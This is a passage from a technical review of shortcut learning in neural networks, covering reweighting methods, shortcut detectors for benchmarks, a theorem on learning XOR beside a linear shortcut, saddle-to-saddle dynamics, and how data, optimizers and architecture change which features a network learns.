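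| Training data | Ordinary | Nam and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all images have a strong shortcut | 53.4 | 64.6 |
| Few images have a strong shortcut | 89.8 | 63.3 |
| No shortcut | 94.1 | 70.2 |

When few images have a shortcut, the helper network learns the digits from the images without one. The method then reduces the weight of the images needed to learn the core feature. Kuang and colleagues mostly fixed this problem by destroying the core feature in the helper's training images, for example by cutting each image into patches and shuffling them. When the data had no shortcut, this raised accuracy from 70.2% to 93.2%. The fix requires knowing what kind of feature the core feature is, but not what the shortcut is.

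Dagaev and colleagues' method worked even when only 30% of images contained the shortcut. This may be because their linear helper could not learn much about most CIFAR-10 objects from the other 70%. If so, severely limiting capacity has an advantage over early stopping, but Kuang and colleagues did not test linear helpers.

In their experiments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training from 50.9% to 59.5% for online comments but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MNLI. Liu and colleagues had reported almost the same accuracy for the method on MNLI, 72.6%, but only 67.9% for ordinary training, so the two sets of MNLI results differ mostly in how well ordinary training did.

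### Withholding the core feature from a large model

Shuffling the patches works by limiting what the helper can see, which makes its capacity less important. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to tests in which a model answers questions about images or videos. They train a detector on the text of some of the questions, without the images or videos, and test it on the rest. Any correct answers must therefore come from something other than the visual input.

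The main detector was Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, training on the other questions raised its score from 24.7 to 42.7. One reason is that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". A random forest, a much simpler classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 43.0% on the same test, compared with 34.0% for answering from the frequencies of the answers. Some of its inputs were statistics computed from the correct answers to other questions, so this score does not show what an ordinary model could achieve.

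A test may contain shortcuts even if a detector finds none. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, training changed Qwen2-7B's score by less than a point. But GPT-4o, a larger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images, probably by using knowledge it already had. Brown and colleagues therefore treat a detector's score as a lower limit on what a stronger model could exploit.

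### Using a shortcut and over-relying on it

Dagaev and colleagues showed that linear networks use shortcuts, and Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks have almost no shortcut bias. Both can be true because a network can use a shortcut without over-relying on it. Dagaev and colleagues did not compare their networks with the best possible classifier, so their results show only that the networks used shortcuts.

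In the experiments on pairs of classes, the colored line appeared in 30% of the training images and always matched the class. The best classifier for such data would use the line when there is one and the object when there isn't, so it would misclassify every test image with a misleading line. Low accuracy on those images therefore isn't evidence of a bias in either the linear or the deep network. Shah and colleagues' networks, however, did rely too much on an unreliable linear feature.

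On colored MNIST, color was useful to the linear classifier, raising its accuracy from 90.8% to 97.0%. The classifier also used shape, since it classified 61.7% of plain digits correctly, when chance is 10%. The evidence of over-reliance is stronger for ResNet-56, which could learn to classify plain digits with 99.6% accuracy but used color in place of this nearly perfect core feature. But when two features are both nearly perfect, the data do not determine how much weight each should get. A fair test of over-reliance would make color clearly less predictive than shape, as Hermann and colleagues did with their two features.

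A preference for low rank can't explain the results on pairs of classes, because a linear classifier for two classes has rank one whichever features it uses. The linear network learned the colored line because the line was predictive and a linear function could detect it.

Reweighting makes a network rely on a feature less than its training data justify. This helps if the feature will stop predicting the label, but it's impossible to tell from the training data whether it will. If the feature remains predictive, relying on it less hurts performance. Clark and colleagues give the example of a question that begins "How many", which rules out every answer that isn't a number. Letting the small model eliminate those answers before the large model chose improved accuracy even on the test designed to penalize shortcuts, from 66.1% to 68.4%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar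 case in reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer and often favor the longer one. Two methods for reducing this reliance on length also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people did prefer the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

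## Which feature is learned first, and what data and the optimizer change

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, proves that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first and the core feature later, which is the order Just Train Twice depends on. The proof also explains how the shortcut then keeps the network from learning the core feature.

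### A linear shortcut beside an XOR signal

Each example in the dataset is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, exclusive or (XOR), is the core feature. The third number is the shortcut feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The other numbers are random.

The first two numbers place each example at a corner of a square, with each class at two opposite corners. This is the four-cluster cross turned by 45 degrees, so no linear boundary on these two numbers separates the classes. Four ReLU units can compute the rule exactly:

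f(x) = ½ [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)].

The shortcut needs only two units, because x₃ = ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(−x₃). The first weight matrix has rank two in the XOR network and rank one in the shortcut network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar study a wider network that starts from small weights. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes. Each step uses new examples, so the network cannot memorize the exceptions to the shortcut. Their theorem requires large batches and a share of exceptions that shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input dimension d grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the exceptions.

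A lack of capacity or data does not explain this failure. Glasgow had proved that the same kind of network learns XOR from roughly d examples (times a power of log d) when there is no shortcut, and the new theorem covers about as much training. Since the XOR rule makes no errors, the network relies on the shortcut more than the data justify. This reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly because exceptions to the shortcut are rare.

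### How the shortcut gets ahead

At the start of training, the network's output is close to zero for every example, so all examples affect the weights equally. A unit's weight on the shortcut then changes at a rate of roughly a(½ − λ), where a is the unit's output weight, and this rate hardly depends on the unit's other weights.

The XOR weights get a much weaker push. Flipping the signs of the first two inputs leaves the label unchanged but reverses the direction in which the example pushes a unit's XOR weights. The two pushes cancel unless the unit is active for only one of the two examples. A similar cancellation held back the slab weights in Shah's theorem. Here, a unit's initial weight is spread over all d inputs, so flipping the first two changes whether the unit is active in only about one in √d cases. With 10,000 inputs, the shortcut's initial push is therefore on the order of 100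 times as strong.

Both kinds of weight then grow roughly in proportion to their size, so the shortcut keeps its lead. In a very short first phase of training, any shortcut weight whose sign disagrees with its unit's output weight changes sign. In the next phase, the shortcut weights outgrow all the others until the network's answers match the shortcut on almost every example. The XOR weights grow slowly up to this point, but nothing suppresses them.

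Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of training. It has two causes. Examples that follow the shortcut now have large correct scores, so they produce almost no gradient. The shortcut also determines whether a unit is active, so opposing updates to the XOR weights nearly cancel.

### When exceptions are more common

In the third phase, the shortcut weight w₃ grows at a speed proportional to

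w₃ · (1 − λ − σ(γ)),

where γ is the size of the network's typical score and σ turns a score into a probability. Growth stops when σ(γ) = 1 − λ, which is when the network's confidence matches the shortcut's accuracy. If the share of exceptions stays constant as d grows, the network can reach this point. The exceptions then still produce a substantial gradient, which gives the XOR weights a chance to grow.

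LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with 100 inputs. When exceptions were common enough, several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified the exceptions correctly too. Some units specialized in XOR and others in the shortcut, which never fully disappeared from the network.

A simplified calculation for a single unit gives the time until its XOR weight overtakes its shortcut weight. The table assumes that the shortcut weight has already stopped growing and that the XOR weight starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

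| Exceptions to the shortcut | Time until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 571 |

In this model, the shortcut only delays learning of the core feature, but the delay can easily exceed the length of a training run. Memorization can prevent the network from switching to the core feature at all, because once the network has memorized the examples that the shortcut gets wrong, they no longer produce a gradient that favours the core feature. This may have happened in Shah's experiment with an unreliable linear feature.

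The theorem also implies that the first training run in Just Train Twice must last at least until the shortcut dominates, because before then the examples the network misclassifies may not be the exceptions to the shortcut.

### Learning one unit at a time

The XOR proof concerns one data set. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a more general account of why networks learn simple solutions first. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Training slows near a saddle, producing a plateau in the loss, and speeds up again as the weights move away.

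They first prove that a narrow network's stopping points, where the gradient is zero, are also stopping points for wider networks. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its lowest possible loss. A network with two units can compute the same function by setting the second unit's weights to zero, and its gradient is then also zero. But the wider network can usually reach a lower loss, so this point is typically a saddle for it.

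The second part of the argument concerns the path between saddles. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network keeps behaving as if it had one unit fewer. In a ReLU network this also holds for units whose weights are proportional, and in a linear network for units whose weights are linearly dependent. Training that starts near such an arrangement can move from a solution with one effective unit to a solution with two, and so on. The number of effective units means something different in each architecture:

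| Architecture | What increases from stage to stage |
|---|---|
| Linear network | Rank |
| ReLU network | Kinks, where the slope of the function changes |
| Convolutional network | Convolutional filters |
| Self-attention (the mixing step in transformers) | Attention heads |

In linear networks, the data determine the stages of learning. Weights grow fastest along the direction with the strongest correlation between input and output, as in the equation for singular values. If two directions have equally strong correlations, the network learns them together, in one stage instead of two.

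In linear self-attention, which omits the softmax, the stages come from the random starting weights. In a simple version, the size v of a head's weights grows as dv/dt = v². If one head starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the second has reached only about 0.002 when the first reaches 1. Adding heads shortens the plateaus because several are more likely to start at similar sizes, whereas adding units to a linear network has little effect on its plateaus.

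This account connects low rank with simple features, since a ReLU network with k effective units has a first weight matrix of rank at most k. But a network whose first weight matrix has low rank can still need many units. A linear feature and a seven-band slab both need only a first weight matrix of rank one, but the slab's score has to change sign six times, which takes at least five kinks and so at least five units. A preference for few units would therefore favour the linear feature, even though a preference for low rank would not.

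The evidence for ReLU networks is also weaker. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and the connecting paths exist, but they analyse how training moves between saddles only for networks with one hidden layer that are linear or quadratic in their first-layer weights. For ReLU networks, they rely on simulations. Tanh networks begin with rank-one weights but don't generally go through the same stages. Large random starting weights usually eliminate the stages. A linear network with a single output, such as a linear classifier for two classes, doesn't pass through a sequence of ranks either, because one unit can already compute every function the network can.

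### Leaving the first plateau in deep networks

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks with small starting weights leave the saddle at zero during training. In the optimal escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This guaranteed ratio is 2 in the sixteenth layer but only 1.19 in the second, so the bound is weak for shallow networks.

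Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activations and one output. Its length depends on how many layers start with small weights, rather than on the total depth. If these weights have scale ε, the length is proportional to log(1/ε) for two such layers, 1/ε for three and 1/ε² for four. At ε = 0.01, these factors are 4.6, 100 and 10,000. If a network hasn't learned a feature by the end of training, the long plateau may therefore be the only reason.

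Rawal and DeWeese's result also qualifies the idea that networks learn one feature at a time. As a network with a single output leaves the first saddle, it starts learning all the features that correlate linearly with the label together, in proportions set by the target and the spread of the inputs. Both features in Hermann's task correlate linearly with the label, so the network would start learning them together, with amplification shifting the proportions toward the shortcut. In the XOR data, only the shortcut correlates linearly with the label, which fits the theorem that the network learns it first. Rawal and DeWeese don't prove their result for either data set.

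### When more data favours the core feature

The preceding results describe the order of learning during a training run. Marty and colleagues instead predict which feature a fully trained network will use, given the number of training examples. Under their compression account, the network uses the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = description length + N × cost per example,

where N is the number of examples and the cost per example is that of correcting the rule's errors.

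Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and gives the wrong label 10% of the time. Correcting its errors costs

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits per example.

A core rule takes 1,000 bits to describe but makes no errors. Writing out the labels without any rule costs one bit each. The total costs in bits are:

| Examples | No rule | Shortcut | Core rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 1,000 |
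| 100 | 100 | 57 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 479 | 1,000 |
| 2,111 | 2,111 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,700 | 1,000 |

Below about 20 examples, memorizing the labels is favored. The shortcut is favored from there to about 2,100 examples, and the core rule after that. If the shortcut were wrong only 1% of the time, the core rule would not be favored until about 12,000 examples. As in the XOR model, the switch to the core rule happens later when exceptions to the shortcut are rarer.

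More data can also have the opposite effect. If labels are noisy, the core feature makes some errors, and a complicated shortcut might predict the recorded labels better. The theory then predicts that a network will use the core feature at moderate amounts of data, and the complicated shortcut once there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh its complexity.

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on a modified colored MNIST, in which the task is to tell whether a digit is at least 5. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. In one version of the dataset, the digit determined the label and color predicted it 75% of the time. As they added training data, the networks switched from relying on color to relying on digit shape.

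In the other version, the digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. The color predicted the label perfectly within each of two groups of images, but the link between color and label was reversed from one group to the other. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which group an image belonged to, and the networks had to memorize 100 such patterns to use the color. Reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then declined as the networks learned to combine color and pattern.

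Across many variations, the predicted and observed amounts of data at the switch correlated at 0.976. The networks switched to the digit with less data when color was less predictive, and switched away from the digit only with more data when there were more patterns to memorize. They switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only rules that use separate sets of features.

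The way Marty and colleagues estimated description length makes the high correlation less surprising. They trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the extra errors each network made before learning the feature. A feature therefore counts as "simple" if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features can predict which one a network will use when both are present, but it doesn't explain why some features are easier to learn.

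### Adam and SGD

The optimizer SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as those with large gradients.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can change the features a network uses. In its dataset, the negative examples form one cluster on the left of a plane, and the positive examples form two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates most examples, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster, so it also uses the vertical coordinate.

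In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, gradient descent provably turns every hidden unit toward the horizontal axis, which gives a linear boundary. The vertical gradient is small because the contributions from the upper and lower clusters largely cancel. A simplified version of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it takes equally large steps in both directions. Many units then end up on the diagonals, and the boundary bends.

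The first weight matrix has rank one in the first case and rank two in the second. The optimizer therefore changes both the rank and the use of the second feature, and in the proof both changes result from the size of the steps. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss, and that the two features lie along separate input coordinates. The last assumption matters because rotating the inputs changes a sign-based update. Shah's team rotated their inputs at random and found that changing the optimizer made no difference.

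The table below shows how well networks trained with each optimizer did when a shortcut failed. In the first test, a colored patch indicated a digit's class during training, and the colors were swapped for testing. The other tests used collages in which the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time. For the collages, the table gives each network's accuracy on its worst combination of digit and photograph.

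| Test | SGD (%) | Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with the patch colors swapped | 66.6 | 86.0 |
| Collages | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Collages with the digit blacked out | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| Collages, after retraining the last layer | 71.0 | 84.7 |

Adam did better on every test but didn't come close to removing the bias. On the collages, a network trained with Adam still misclassified about 86% of the worst group, even though the photograph alone was enough to classify every image.

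### Muon

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that an optimizer with less simplicity bias can also worsen shortcut learning. Muon, a recent optimizer popular for its speed, adjusts each gradient matrix so that all its nonzero singular values are about 1. The weights then move equally fast in all the directions in the gradient.

In a linear network, gradient descent learns stronger features first, and the time each feature takes is inversely proportional to its strength. A simplified version of Muon learns all features at once, and the time each takes is proportional to the square root of its strength. A feature a quarter as strong as another takes four times as long under gradient descent but half as long under the simplified Muon.

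The team then trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position indicated the class. SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on plain digits when the pixel was faint, but lower accuracy when it was bright. This fits the theory for linear networks, in which SGD learns the stronger feature first. That helps if the stronger feature is the core feature and hurts if it is the shortcut. SGD also beat Adam in some of these tests, so Adam's advantage in the experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues depends on the data as well.

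In another of their experiments, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven encodings and had to produce the same four target vectors through seven output layers. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and output layer. Both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly. With SGD, the shared hidden layer had a rank of about 4, and the network also gave correct answers for the 35 combinations left out of training. With the simplified Muon, the effective rank was much higher, and the network failed on most of those combinations.

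In this experiment, the data and architecture were fixed, and the network with lower rank generalized better. So low rank does not always favour a solution that fails when conditions change. But the optimizer changed the whole course of training as well as the rank, so the experiment does not show that low rank caused the better generalization.

### Batch size and noise

Batch size and image noise can also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that networks trained on a two-class version of colored MNIST learned color quickly and relied on the digit only later. Smaller batches reduced the final shortcut bias. Adding random noise to the images increased it, even though the noise carried no information about the label. The noise may have made the digits harder to recognize without hiding the color.

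The paper explains the effect of batch size with a model from game theory. Each training example is a player that chooses either the core or the shortcut feature, and it gets a higher reward when its gradient agrees with the average gradient of the batch. In this model, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches helps the core feature. The model assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features. In the XOR simulations, this split appeared only once the network had begun to learn the core feature.

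A simpler possible explanation is that smaller batches allow more updates in each pass through the data. The networks learned the digit later than the color, so extra updates alone could reduce the bias.

### Parity features in fully connected networks and transformers

XOR is the smallest example of a parity rule, in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd or even number of ones. Larger subsets make the rule much harder to learn, because no smaller group of those inputs carries any information about the label. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity features to control availability and predictivity separately. Each feature is a string of bits, about half of which determine the label. Longer strings make a feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive.

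Paren compared a fully connected network with three layers and a transformer with three blocks. With 8,000 examples and a single error-free feature, both could reliably learn strings of up to 16 bits. With ten times as much data, the fully connected network could learn 22 bits. The transformer got worse instead, as the following accuracies for an 18-bit feature show:

| Training examples | Training, 10,000 steps (%) | Test, 10,000 steps (%) | Training, steps scaled with data (%) | Test, steps scaled with data (%) |
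|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The transformer could not fit its 80,000 training examples in 10,000 steps, but it learned the rule perfectly in 100,000 steps. More data therefore favours a complex feature only if training also lasts long enough. The networks in the compression study trained until they stopped improving, so they mostly avoided this problem.

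The transformer handled unreliable features better than the fully connected network did, but handled complex ones worse. This also held when Paren combined five features, each harder but more predictive than the one before. With 8,000 examples, the smallest transformer reached almost 78% accuracy, far above any fully connected network. With much more data, the fully connected networks did better. Larger transformers did not consistently benefit from more data, and only two transformer sizes did best with the largest training set.

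These differences may not be due to architecture alone, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and the two networks also differed in learning rate and regularization.

The experiment closest to shortcut learning combined five easy features, each of which predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, with one harder feature that always did. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. But when the easy features had 4 or 6 bits each, neither network learned to use the reliable feature if it had 10 or more bits, although both could learn a 16-bit feature on its own. When the easy features had 2 bits each, the networks failed only if the reliable feature had 14 or more bits.

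The easy features may have drawn the networks away from the reliable one, as in the XOR theorem. They also added 10 to 30 bits to the input, which makes the relevant bits harder to find. Replacing the easy features with the same number of random bits would separate these two effects. Paren ran a similar test with two features and found that the extra random bits usually mattered less than the other factors, which suggests input length was not the main problem.
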